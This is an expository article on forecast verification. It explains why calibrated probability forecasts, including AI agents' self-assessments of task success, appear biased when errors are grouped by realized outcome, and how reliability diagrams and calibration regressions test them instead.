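# Apparent optimism and pessimism when AI forecasting errors are grouped by realized outcome

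## Forecasts, outcomes and the ways to compare them

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1. Forecast verification checks these forecasts against what happened. Meteorologists developed many of its methods, which people now also apply to economic forecasts, supermarket demand and the predictions of AI systems. One common check is to group the cases by outcome and examine the forecasts in each group. Even correct probabilities then look too low for the events that occurred and too high for those that did not.

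For example, an AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a file editor and a command line, might estimate its chance of success on each of many programming tasks. If somebody later sorts the tasks into passes and failures, the estimates look too high on the failures and too low on the passes. This pattern alone does not show that the agent is overconfident about the tasks it fails or underconfident about the tasks it passes.

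High estimates on failed tasks do not by themselves show that an agent is overconfident. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always estimates 0.8 matches its record exactly, yet it gives 0.8 to every task it fails. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) grouped three models' estimates by outcome on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding changes to existing software. On failed tasks, 62% of the estimates were 0.7 or higher, and on passed tasks, only 11% were below 0.3. The agent that always estimates 0.8 would get 100% and 0% on the same two counts. Comparing average estimates with actual success rates does show that the agents in the experiment were biased. When agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work, they put the chance of success at 73% on average, while the true rate was 35%.

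### Where the probabilities come from

Brown (2002) points out in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* that an unqualified forecast of "rain today" amounts to a probability of 1. A 40% chance of rain leaves a 60% chance of a dry day. Weather services get these probabilities from equations fitted to past data, from ensembles (many runs of one weather model) or from a human forecaster's judgement. Forecasts are checked in basically the same way whatever their source, which is why the methods also apply to language models.

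The usual way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting by language models, uses a short template, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reprints. The template describes the model as an expert "superforecaster" (a person with an unusually good forecasting record), includes the question, some background and the closing date, and requires a number between 0 and 1 under all circumstances. The prompt's wording affects the results. With no searching allowed in either case, replacing the paper's own longer prompt with this template lowered the model's score from 70.6 to 65.3 on an index where higher is better.

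More elaborate set-ups let the model do research first. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,568 finished events from Polymarket, a market where people trade on what will happen, and picks several past dates for each event. At each date, the agent can run code and can search and read only news articles from that day or earlier before it commits to a probability for each possible outcome. The environment hides the real outcome from the agent and uses it only for scoring, since otherwise the forecasts would be worth very little.

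Researchers can also measure a language model's confidence without asking for it. The model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers can look up the probability it gives to "C" in a multiple-choice answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared these token probabilities with stated ones for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Token probabilities tended to be higher, and stated ones often fell on multiples of 5%, as people's do. They also found a problem with token probabilities. If the model has already written "the answer should be C" while reasoning, the token probability for C mostly reflects that sentence.

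When the event is the model's own success at a task, the forecast is a self-assessment. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, collected these forecasts for 1,140 Python problems. Their prompt includes the problem, an instruction not to solve it yet, and a warning that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a very costly mistake. It then asks, "how likely is it that you would solve it correctly?" The model must reply with only a percentage between 0% and 100%. It attempts the problem in a separate run, which supplies the outcome. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for this experiment because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the whole problem before giving its estimate.

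A self-assessment can also be made during or after a task. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before the agent began work, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and after it had produced a solution. The estimates came from a second agent running on the same underlying model. Each estimate is a probability given the information available at that moment, so the estimates can change between the start and the end of a task without either being a mistake.

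### Error, base rate, calibration and bias

The forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If an agent gives itself a 0.8 chance of success and succeeds, the error is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. If it fails, the error is 0.8 − 0 = +0.8. A positive error means the forecast was too high. A forecast of success that is too high is too optimistic, but most people would call a forecast of a flood that is too high pessimistic, so the sign of the error is less ambiguous than the words "optimistic" and "pessimistic".

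Write f for the forecast and x for the outcome, and put a bar over a letter for its average over all cases. The base rate, x̄, is the share of all cases in which the event happened. The overall bias is the mean forecast minus the base rate:

overall bias = f̄ − x̄

This is also the average of all the individual errors. Calibration is a stricter requirement. Among cases given the same forecast, the event has to happen with that frequency:

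p(x = 1 | f) = f, for every value of f in use

The upright bar means "given". Of all the tasks forecast at 0.8, then, 80% should succeed.

In an invented data set, an agent gives a self-assessment of either 0.8 or 0.4 before each of 100 tasks.

| Forecast | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.4 |
| All tasks (mean forecast 0.6) | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.6 |

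The agent is calibrated, since the first and last columns agree in both rows. Its mean forecast is (50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.6 and the base rate is 60/100 = 0.6, so the overall bias is zero. This is true of any calibrated agent, because if the forecasts match the frequencies at each level, their averages must match too.

A forecaster can have no overall bias and still be poorly calibrated. If the agent swapped its two answers, giving 0.4 before the 50 easier tasks and 0.8 before the 50 harder ones, its mean forecast would still be 0.6 and its overall bias would still be zero, but tasks forecast at 0.4 would succeed 80% of the time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) makes the same point about supermarket sales, where assigning good forecasts to the wrong products leaves the average error unchanged. A lack of overall bias is desirable, but it is weak evidence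 that the individual forecasts are reliable.

Calibrated forecasts can still lack discrimination, meaning a difference between the forecasts for cases where the event happened and the forecasts for cases where it did not. If an agent forecasts a 0.6 chance of success on each of 100 tasks and 60 succeed, it is calibrated, but its forecasts don't help in choosing which tasks to delegate.

Different fields use different names for overall bias. In weather forecasting, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research calls it bias and describes it as the correspondence between the mean forecast and the mean observation. Papers on language models usually call it overconfidence, which Michael and colleagues define as mean confidence minus accuracy. Across their 11 models, mean stated confidence in the chosen answers was 88% and accuracy was 79%, a bias of +9 percentage points.

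Real forecasts can also be more biased than others and still discriminate better. Brown gives figures for two experienced forecasters who predicted icing on aircraft near large US cities. Their outlooks, made 12 to 18 hours ahead, averaged 0.52, and icing occurred in 52% of cases. Their forecasts for the next 1 to 8 hours averaged 0.46, but icing occurred in only 35% of cases, so these forecasts were too high by 0.11 on average. The short-range forecasts still discriminated better, averaging 0.66 when icing occurred and 0.37 when it did not, compared with 0.59 and 0.45 for the unbiased outlooks.

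### Two ways to split the same data

Forecasts can do well on one measure and badly on another, but all the measures describe the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which records how often each forecast occurs together with each outcome. If the order of the cases does not matter, this distribution contains all the information about forecast quality. Murphy and Winkler (1987) set out this framework, which the field still uses, in *A general framework for forecast verification*. Glahn (2004) called the paper a landmark, and perhaps the most important that Allan Murphy, a prolific writer on forecast verification, co-authored. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1992) applied the framework to probability forecasts, as an alternative to computing only a few overall scores.

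For the 100 tasks, the joint distribution has four entries. A forecast of 0.8 followed by success makes up 0.40 of all cases, 0.8 followed by failure 0.10, 0.4 followed by success 0.20, and 0.4 followed by failure 0.30. Because the entries must add up to 1, any three determine the fourth. The icing forecasters could choose among 13 probabilities, which gives 26 entries and 25 free numbers, and a single summary score can hardly capture all that information.

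Murphy and Winkler showed that the joint distribution can be factored, or written as a product, in two ways. One starts from the forecast:

p(f, x) = p(f) × p(x | f)

Here p(f) is how often the forecaster uses each probability, and p(x | f) is how often the event happens after that forecast. This is called the calibration-refinement factorization. In the example, half of the forecasts are 0.8 and 80% of those tasks succeed, so the entry for "0.8 and success" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

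The likelihood-base rate factorization starts from the outcome instead:

p(f, x) = p(x) × p(f | x)

Now p(x) is the base rate, and p(f | x) is the distribution of forecasts among cases with the same outcome. Of the 60 successes, two thirds (40) had a forecast of 0.8, and 0.6 × 2/3 is again 0.40. Of the 40 failures, one quarter (10) had a forecast of 0.8.

Both products reproduce the same table without losing information, but they are useful for different questions, which Tichy describes as looking forward and looking backward. The forward question is what will happen, given the forecast. A person deciding whether to delegate a task wants to know this, and calibrated forecasts give the right probabilities for it. The backward question is what the forecast had been, given what happened.

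Doctors know the distinction from diagnostic tests. The chance that a sick person tests positive is a property of the test, but the chance that a person who tests positive is sick also depends on how common the disease is. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, repeat an example from Germany's public health institute about a rapid coronavirus test that detects 80% of infections and gives a negative result for 98% of uninfected people. If 10% of those tested are infected, a positive result means an 81.6% chance of infection. If only 0.05% are infected, it means a 2.0% chance. People find such problems hard even when they have all the numbers. The study gave eight of them to 86 physicians and students, and at least 65% of the answers to each problem were wrong.

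The same is true of forecasts, where the base rate and the mix of cases play the role of prevalence. Given a harder set of 100 tasks, the same calibrated agent might forecast 0.8 for only 10 of them and 0.4 for the other 90. If it stays calibrated, 8 of the first group and 36 of the second succeed. A forecast of 0.8 still means an 80% chance of success, but the share of successes that had a forecast of 0.8 drops from two thirds to 8 out of 44, or 18%. Anyone looking only at the successes would think the agent had become too pessimistic.

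This is why Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, are wary of p(f | x). They accept that it can measure discrimination, but a forecaster can discriminate without being calibrated. An agent that said 0.6 before every success and 0.5 before every failure would separate the two perfectly, but its probabilities shouldn't be taken at face value. They also know of no general theory of what p(f | x) should look like for a good forecaster, whereas the target for p(x | f) is simply f.

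Current papers on language models still confuse calibration with measures that group forecasts by outcome. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of medical uses, defines overconfidence as a tendency to assign high confidence to incorrect predictions, then restates this as confidence in excess of accuracy. An agent that always forecasts 0.8 and succeeds 80% of the time is highly confident in its incorrect predictions, but its confidence does not exceed its accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) ties calibration to being more confident when right than when wrong. A calibrated model whose forecasts vary will show that difference on average, but the difference is a measure of discrimination. The paper also splits the models' confidence by whether the answer was correct and finds no clear distinction between the two distributions. This is good evidence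 of poor discrimination, but testing calibration would require grouping the same answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

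## Why calibrated forecasts look biased when grouped by outcome

Grouping forecasts by outcome fixes the sign of every error, regardless of the forecaster's skill. A probability can't go above 1 or below 0, so the error (forecast minus outcome) can only be zero or negative if the event happens, and zero or positive if it doesn't. For example, a random number generator that spreads its forecasts evenly between 0 and 1 averages about 0.5 in both groups, so it looks 50 percentage points too pessimistic about the successes and 50 points too optimistic about the failures.

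Every agent was therefore too optimistic about the tasks it failed, unless it gave each of them a probability of exactly zero. The sizes of the errors depend on the forecasts, but to judge them we need to know how large they would be for a calibrated forecaster.

### The size of the errors

If a forecaster is calibrated, a share f of the cases given forecast f succeed. The forecast is too low by 1 − f on each success and too high by f on each failure. Averaged over all cases with that forecast, the successes contribute a shortfall of f × (1 − f), and the failures, which make up a share 1 − f, contribute an excess of (1 − f) × f. The total shortfall on successes therefore equals the total excess on failures at every forecast level.

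The averages within each group still differ, because the groups differ in size. Write b for the base rate (x̄ in the earlier formulas) and E[…] for an average over all cases. Dividing by each group's share of the cases gives:

mean shortfall on successes = E[f(1 − f)] / b

mean excess on failures = E[f(1 − f)] / (1 − b)

In the example with 100 tasks, f(1 − f) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for half of the tasks and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the other half, so its mean is 0.20. The base rate is 0.6, so the mean shortfall on successes is 0.20 / 0.6 = 0.33 and the mean excess on failures is 0.20 / 0.4 = 0.50. Counting tasks gives the same answer. Forecasts averaged (40 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4) / 60 = 0.67 for the 60 successes and (10 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.4) / 40 = 0.50 for the 40 failures. The agent is perfectly calibrated, yet it looks 33 percentage points too pessimistic when it succeeds and 50 too optimistic when it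 fails. The two errors cancel when weighted by group size, since 0.6 × (−0.33) + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.

Dividing one formula by the other shows that a calibrated forecaster's shortfall on successes is always (1 − b)/b times its excess on failures, whatever its forecasts are. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) draws this relation as a straight line on which every calibrated forecaster with the same base rate must lie. The perfect forecaster, with no error in either group, is at one end. The forecaster that always gives the base rate is at the other, with a shortfall of 1 − b and an excess of b. For a base rate of 0.6, that shortfall is 0.40 and that excess is 0.60. The example agent's are 0.33 and 0.50, so it is only a sixth of the way from the constant forecast to perfect forecasts. Both errors shrink together along the line, so a calibrated agent that becomes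 less optimistic about its failures also becomes less pessimistic about its successes.

### Rare and common events

The ratio depends only on the base rate, so a different mix of tasks can change which group looks worse. Here is the same calibrated agent on three sets of 100 tasks. The last is the harder set described earlier.

| Tasks forecast at 0.8 / at 0.4 | Base rate | Mean forecast on successes | Shortfall on successes | Excess on failures |
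|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 / 90 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

On the mostly easy tasks, the agent seems seriously overconfident when it fails, while on the mostly hard ones, its larger error seems to be underrating itself when it succeeds. The two errors are equal at a base rate of one half, and the imbalance becomes extreme far from there. For an event that happens once in 100 cases, the average shortfall when it happens is 99 times the average excess when it doesn't, so calibrated forecasts of rare disasters look far too low after a disaster and almost faultless otherwise.

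This arithmetic also explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool gave African-American defendants higher average risk estimates than white defendants. Other analysts replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that if scores are calibrated in two populations, their averages can be equal both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders only if the populations have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. This follows from the ratio above. If both errors were equal across the populations, the ratio (1 − b)/b would be equal too, and so would the base rates,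 unless every error was zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues are right not to dismiss the comparison by outcome, since people who will never reoffend have good reason to care about the average score that people like them receive. But a gap between two populations' averages doesn't show that a given score means something different in each. In the table, the agent's average forecast on failed tasks is 0.70 for the easy set and 0.41 for the hard set, even though a given forecast means the same thing in both sets.

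### Numerical outcomes

Calibrated forecasts of amounts, such as tomorrow's temperature or a day's sales, also look biased when grouped by outcome. The argument from the limits of 0 and 1 doesn't explain this, because the error in such a forecast can be positive or negative at most outcomes.

Lerch and colleagues use a model in which each outcome y is the sum of a predictable part and noise. Both parts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. The outcomes have a variance of 1, of which the noise makes up a share s² and the predictable part the remaining 1 − s². The ideal forecaster knows the predictable part exactly and forecasts it, and nobody with the same information could do better. Among cases with the same outcome y, its forecasts average:

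E[f | y] = (1 − s²) y

A large outcome usually means that both parts were large, and on average each contributes in proportion to its variance. Suppose s² = 2/3 and y = 3. On average, the predictable part then contributed 1 and the noise contributed 2. The ideal forecast therefore averages 1, which looks too low by 2. Forecasts in this group have a standard deviation of about 0.47, so hardly any come near 3. Over all cases, an outcome of 3 or more occurs about once in 740, but the ideal forecaster predicts 3 or more only about once in ten million. It is right to do so this rarely, because the information that would justify such a forecast almost never exists in advance.

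The result doesn't need the bell curve, at least in its general form. For numerical outcomes, calibration means that outcomes average f among the cases with forecast f. The error e = f − y then averages zero at every level of forecast, so it is uncorrelated with the forecast. In terms of covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, Cov(e, f) = 0. Since y = f − e:

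Cov(e, y) = Cov(e, f) − Var(e) = −Var(e)

A variance can't be negative, so a calibrated forecaster's errors are negatively correlated with the outcomes unless every error is zero. The correlation is minus the square root of the share of the outcomes' variance that the forecasts leave unexplained. It is −0.82 in the normal model with s² = 2/3. The derivation also applies to outcomes of 0 and 1, and the correlation for the 100 tasks is −0.91. A plot of errors against outcomes would therefore slope downward, which could look alarming even though the agent's forecasts are calibrated.

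Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the size of the effect for ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data. Let R² be the share of the outcomes' variance that the predictions explain. At outcome y, the mean error is:

E[f − y | y] = −(1 − R²)(y − ȳ)

where ȳ is the average outcome. Applied to the 100 tasks, where R² is 1/6, it gives −5/6 × 0.4 = −0.33 for successes and +5/6 × 0.6 = +0.50 for failures, the same figures as before. With more than two possible outcomes, the straight line is exact only if the average inputs also change in a straight line with the outcome, as they do in normally distributed data. In other data it is an approximation, sometimes a poor one.

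People usually select all cases above a cutoff, such as days hotter than an old record, rather than cases with one exact outcome. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that the effect also appears in these groups, whatever the shape of the distribution. An ideal forecast of the mean averages over all the outcomes that could follow from the available information, on both sides of the cutoff. Discarding the lower outcomes leaves a group with a higher mean than the forecast. Raising the cutoff discards the lowest remaining outcomes, so the apparent underprediction grows or stays the same.

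In one of their illustrations, the forecast for a place with a record of 40 °C is centred on 41 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If this distribution is correct, outcomes above 40 °C average 41.3 °C, so the forecast looks 0.3 degrees too low. The same forecast looks 1.5 degrees too low for outcomes above 42 °C and 2.4 degrees too low for those above 43 °C. The proof applies to a fixed state of information, but real verification plots pool many places, dates and weather situations, so their curves need not fall steadily even for an ideal forecaster.

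### Items with no sales

Tichy gives an example that uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, instead of a bell curve. A supermarket sells about 10,000 different items and has a forecast of each one's average sales for the day. Actual sales vary around the forecast according to this distribution, so the forecasts are calibrated by construction. A manager then looks at the items that sold nothing. Sales can't be negative, so any item that might sell has a forecast above zero, and the forecast for every one of these items was too high.

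Suppose half of the items in an assortment have a forecast of 1 sale and the other half a forecast of 5. Among the items that sell nothing, the average forecast is 1.07. Among those that sell eight, it is 5.00, which is three too low. The errors do not follow a straight line. Sales average three per item, but among items that sell exactly three, the average forecast is 3.8, because most of them come from the half with a forecast of 5.

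The reasonable forecast for a given outcome therefore depends on the other products for sale. If a small dealer sells ten luxury cars in a day, sales were probably unusually high and the forecast too low. If a supermarket sells ten bottles of orange juice in a day, sales were probably disappointing and the forecast too high. Tichy makes the same comparison for a noon temperature of 10 °C, which is warm for Oslo in January and very cold for Dallas in July.

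### Regression to the mean

This pattern is called regression to the mean. It occurs whenever two paired measurements are not perfectly correlated, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains with exam marks. Students with an extremely high mark on a midterm will on average get a less extreme mark on the final, because part of the first mark was luck that doesn't carry over. In forecasting, the outcome corresponds to the midterm mark, since an extreme outcome usually owes something to chance that no forecast could include. People's ratings of their own ability show a related pattern when researchers group them by test score, although those ratings are also noisy.

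Regression to the mean occurs in both directions. Short fathers tend to have taller sons, and short sons tend to have taller fathers, as *Regressive research* points out. In that paper's simulated data, the lowest quarter of cases on one measure averaged 1.28 standard deviations below the mean on that measure but only 0.35 below the mean on the other.

Although the effect is symmetrical, grouping by forecast isn't misleading in the way that grouping by outcome is, because calibrated forecasts are less spread out than outcomes. In the normal model with s² = 2/3, forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.58 and outcomes have one of 1. When the forecast is one standard deviation above average, at 0.58, the outcomes also average 0.58. That is only 0.58 standard deviations above average for outcomes, so there is regression in standardised units, but in the original units the average outcome equals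 the forecast. When the outcome is one standard deviation above average, at 1, the forecasts average 0.33. Calibration already allows for regression from forecast to outcome, and no adjustment can allow for it in both directions at once.

Astronomers found the same asymmetry when they trained a neural network to predict the long-wavelength infrared light and dust properties of 4,333 galaxies from shorter wavelengths. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) reports that the network underestimated the largest values and overestimated the smallest, especially for dust temperature, where R² was only 0.46. By the straight-line formula, the prediction for a galaxy whose dust is 5 degrees warmer than average should be about 2.7 degrees too low. The paper attributes the pattern to information missing from the inputs. If the true values had been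 higher on average than the predictions at some predicted level, training would have raised those predictions, at least as long as the training data resembled the test data. The paper concludes that the pattern is not a bias and that nobody should correct for it.

### When the pattern disappears

Better information weakens the effect. Every formula above has a factor for the unpredictable part of the outcome, and as that part shrinks, the average forecast at each outcome approaches that outcome. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, showed this with a linear model that estimated the amount of iron in a star from simulated starlight. The slope of predicted values against true ones, which would be 1 without the effect, was 0.63 with 10 informative points of the spectrum and a lot of measurement noise. Increasing the number of points to 100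 raised the slope to 0.85, and also cutting the noise to a tenth raised it to 0.998.

The apparent bias disappears completely only under perfect prediction. Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, give this as a corollary in the theory of statistical estimation and call it well known. In the notation used here, if outcomes average f among cases with forecast f, then E[fy] = E[f²]. If forecasts also average y among cases with outcome y, then E[fy] = E[y²]. The mean squared error is E[f²] − 2E[fy] + E[y²], and substituting both equations makes it zero, which means the forecasts are never wrong.

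A forecaster can remove the pattern by giving up calibration, but the forecasts become much less accurate. In the normal model with s² = 2/3, tripling every forecast removes it, because the forecasts at outcome y then average y. Mean squared error rises from 2/3 to 2, twice the error from predicting zero every time, and when the forecast is 3, the outcomes average 1. For the 100 tasks, the same kind of stretching would turn the forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4 into 1.8 and −0.6, neither of which is a valid probability.

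Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, accept a milder form of this trade. They found the pattern in four common machine-learning methods and added a constraint to two of them. The average prediction had to equal the average outcome, both among cases with below-average outcomes and among cases with above-average outcomes. In a simulation with a linear relationship, the constraint raised the slope for one method, kernel ridge regression, from 0.61 to 0.88 on new data, but the typical error (the root mean squared error) also rose, from 0.54 to 0.64.

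Grouping forecasts by outcome is sensible for some purposes. For example, a researcher may use predictions in place of unmeasured outcomes and look for links with another variable. In their 2026 paper, Lee and Chen show that the shrinkage in the predictions carries over to the estimated association. If R² is 1/3 and the other variable is related to the predictions only through the outcome, the estimated association is a third of its true size. This is an error in the later analysis, even though the predictions themselves were fine.

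Much of this literature comes from research on brain age, where models predict people's ages from brain scans and researchers treat the prediction error as a sign of fast or slow ageing. The models overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. The error is more strongly related to true age when the scans predict age poorly, as *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* notes and the covariance formula implies. Researchers often correct for this by fitting a line to the predictions by true age and subtracting the average error at each person's age. In *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features*, this reduced the mean absolute error for 179 people from 1.55 to 1.41 years. But the correction uses each person's true age, so the improvement doesn't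 measure how well the model could predict an unknown age. A forecaster can't make the same correction because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

### Real bias behind the same pattern

Biased forecasts also have this pattern, so it doesn't show that forecasts are sound. The icing forecasts that Brown described are a real example. For the long-range outlooks, the shortfall was 0.41 and the excess 0.45, a ratio of 0.91, and the base rate of 52% implies 0.92 for a calibrated forecaster. For the short-range forecasts, the shortfall was 0.34 and the excess 0.37, almost the same ratio. The base rate is needed to tell the two sets apart. Icing occurred in only 35% of the short-range cases, so the ratio should have been 1.86. The excess was far too large for the shortfall, reflecting an overall bias of 0.11.

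Seeing only one of the groups is even more misleading. If the example agent added 0.15 to all of its forecasts, it would become overconfident, but its shortfall on successes would drop from 0.33 to 0.18, so it would seem to have improved if judged on successes alone. In the normal model, Lerch and colleagues include a deliberately bad forecaster that adds 2.5 to every ideal forecast. When the outcome is 3.75, its forecasts average 3.75, so the bias does not show at that outcome. It even gets the best scores when only the largest outcomes count.

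You can calculate the overall bias from the two group averages and the base rate, but you can't establish calibration from them. An agent that said 0.67 before every success and 0.50 before every failure would have the same group averages as the example agent and would separate successes from failures perfectly, but it would not be calibrated.

The starlight example has the same ambiguity. Ting calls the compressed predictions a systematic bias and traces it to noise in the inputs, which flattens the fitted line however much training data there is. When the noise is as large as the real variation in the input, the slope falls by half. Whether the predictions are biased depends on how noisy the new spectra are. If they are as noisy as the training spectra, and everything is normally distributed, the predictions are calibrated, so stars with a predicted value of 1 have true values that average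 1. If the new spectra are free of noise, the same line always predicts 1 for a star whose true value is 2, which is a genuine bias that a better model would remove. In both situations, grouping by true value shows predictions that average half the true value, so only grouping by prediction can distinguish them.

Evaluators can also select cases by outcome without intending to. Imagine 100 questions about whether various events will happen within two years, each with a correct forecast of 0.3. After one year, the only resolved questions are those where the event has already happened, so every answer is yes and the forecasts look 70 percentage points too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) warns that this can make calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated and can partly hide real miscalibration, since forecasts that were too high would look better in such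 a sample. A forecaster who learns from this feedback may get worse. The paper recommends evaluating only forecasts whose full period has ended, even if this means discarding answers that are already known.

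## Checking calibration by grouping on the forecast

An evaluator can avoid this false impression of bias by grouping cases on something the forecaster could know at the time, such as the forecast itself, the question's subject, the date, or a difficulty rating assigned in advance.

To see why, write I for the information the forecaster had. A forecaster who uses it fully states f = p(x = 1 | I). Let G be any group whose membership depends only on I. Then:

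E[x | G] = E[p(x = 1 | I) | G] = E[f | G]

Outcomes and forecasts have the same average within the group, so the mean error is zero apart from chance. The first step holds because membership in G depends only on I. If membership depended on the outcome, learning that a case was in the group would change its probability, and the step would fail.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a general version for daily forecasts. Suppose someone picks a test set of days, using any information available by the day before to decide whether to include each one. A forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must be certain that, in the long run, the share of rainy days in the test set will match the average forecast probability of rain for those days. Dawid notes that this couldn't be true in general if the choice depended on the outcome, since someone could pick only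 the dry days.

Grouping by forecast tests calibration as defined earlier, but other permissible groups can reveal errors that this test misses. Suppose it rains on 60% of days that follow a wet day and 20% of days that follow a dry one, so that a third of all days are rainy. A forecaster who always gives the share of rainy days so far will settle near 0.33 and be calibrated. But on days after rain, this forecast is 27 points too low. The forecaster knew the previous day's weather, so this error is real and could have been avoided.

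Whether something counts as known depends on the time of the forecast. If an agent estimates its chance of success before starting a task, an evaluator shouldn't group the estimates by the total number of steps the agent took, because that number partly depends on how well the work went. If the agent makes the estimate halfway through, the evaluator can group by the number of steps taken so far.

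### Overall bias and the reliability diagram

The simplest check puts all cases in one group and computes the overall bias, f̄ − x̄. Medical statisticians call this calibration-in-the-large, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, calls it the calibration gap. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of heart disease risk on 2 million British patients. The models discriminated about equally well, but one overestimated the risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the calibrated model.

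A calibrated forecaster's measured bias still varies by chance, with a standard error of √(E[f(1 − f)] / n) for n independent cases. For the 100 tasks this is √(0.20 / 100) = 0.045, so a bias of 4 or 5 points is weak evidence of miscalibration.

A reliability diagram makes a separate comparison at each forecast level. The horizontal axis is the forecast and the vertical axis is the share of those cases in which the event happened:

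x̄(f) = (number of events among cases forecast at f) / (number of cases forecast at f)

Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, like the example agent's two points at (0.8, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.4). Points below the diagonal are forecasts that were too high. If an agent is too optimistic about everything, all its points are below the diagonal. If its forecasts are too extreme, the high ones fall below the diagonal and the low ones above it, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal.

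Each point has sampling error. With 50 tasks at 0.8, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or about 6 points. A perfectly calibrated agent would succeed on 35 to 45 of those tasks about 95% of the time, so its point could fall anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 400 tasks at that forecast level. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise curve.

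When forecasts take many different values, evaluators usually sort them into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and plot one point per bin. The choice of bins can change the diagram a lot. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different diagrams.

### Telling optimism from overconfidence

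Two numbers can summarise the shape of the curve. An evaluator runs a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the forecasts, which means finding the a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable under this equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(f / (1 − f))

Here p is the fitted probability of the event. The log-odds are 0 for a forecast of 0.5, 1.39 for 0.8 and −0.41 for 0.4. Calibrated forecasts have an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A negative intercept means the forecasts are too high, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

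The table compares three agents on the same 100 tasks, of which 50 are easier (80% succeed) and 50 are harder (40% succeed). The optimistic agent doubles the correct odds on every task. The overconfident agent squares them, which pushes its forecasts towards 0 and 1. The last column is the average absolute gap between forecast and success rate.

| Agent | Forecast, easier tasks | Forecast, harder tasks | Overall bias | Intercept | Slope | Average gap |
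|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.13 | −0.69 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Overconfident | 0.94 | 0.31 | +0.02 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

Overall bias detects the optimistic agent's error but barely detects that of the overconfident agent, whose forecasts are 14 points too high on the easier tasks and 9 points too low on the harder ones. The slope detects the overconfidence but barely detects the optimism. The average gap is about the same for both agents, so it doesn't distinguish them.

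Restating every question as its opposite also distinguishes the optimistic agent from the overconfident one. If the agents forecast failure instead of success, the optimistic agent's forecasts would be too low, and its bias and intercept would change sign. The overconfident agent's slope would still be 0.5.

Papers often use one word for both problems, so it helps to check which one the word refers to. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models for the probability that biological hypotheses were true, when half of them were. The models' probabilities were too low on average, which the paper calls underconfidence. But the implied probabilities that the hypotheses were false were too high by the same amount, so "pessimistic" describes the models better.

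If the slope isn't 1, the intercept in the equation above measures the shift only at a forecast of 0.5. To measure the overall tendency to forecast too high or too low, statisticians fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept, as *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* describes. For the overconfident agent, this intercept is −0.18, which reflects its small positive bias.

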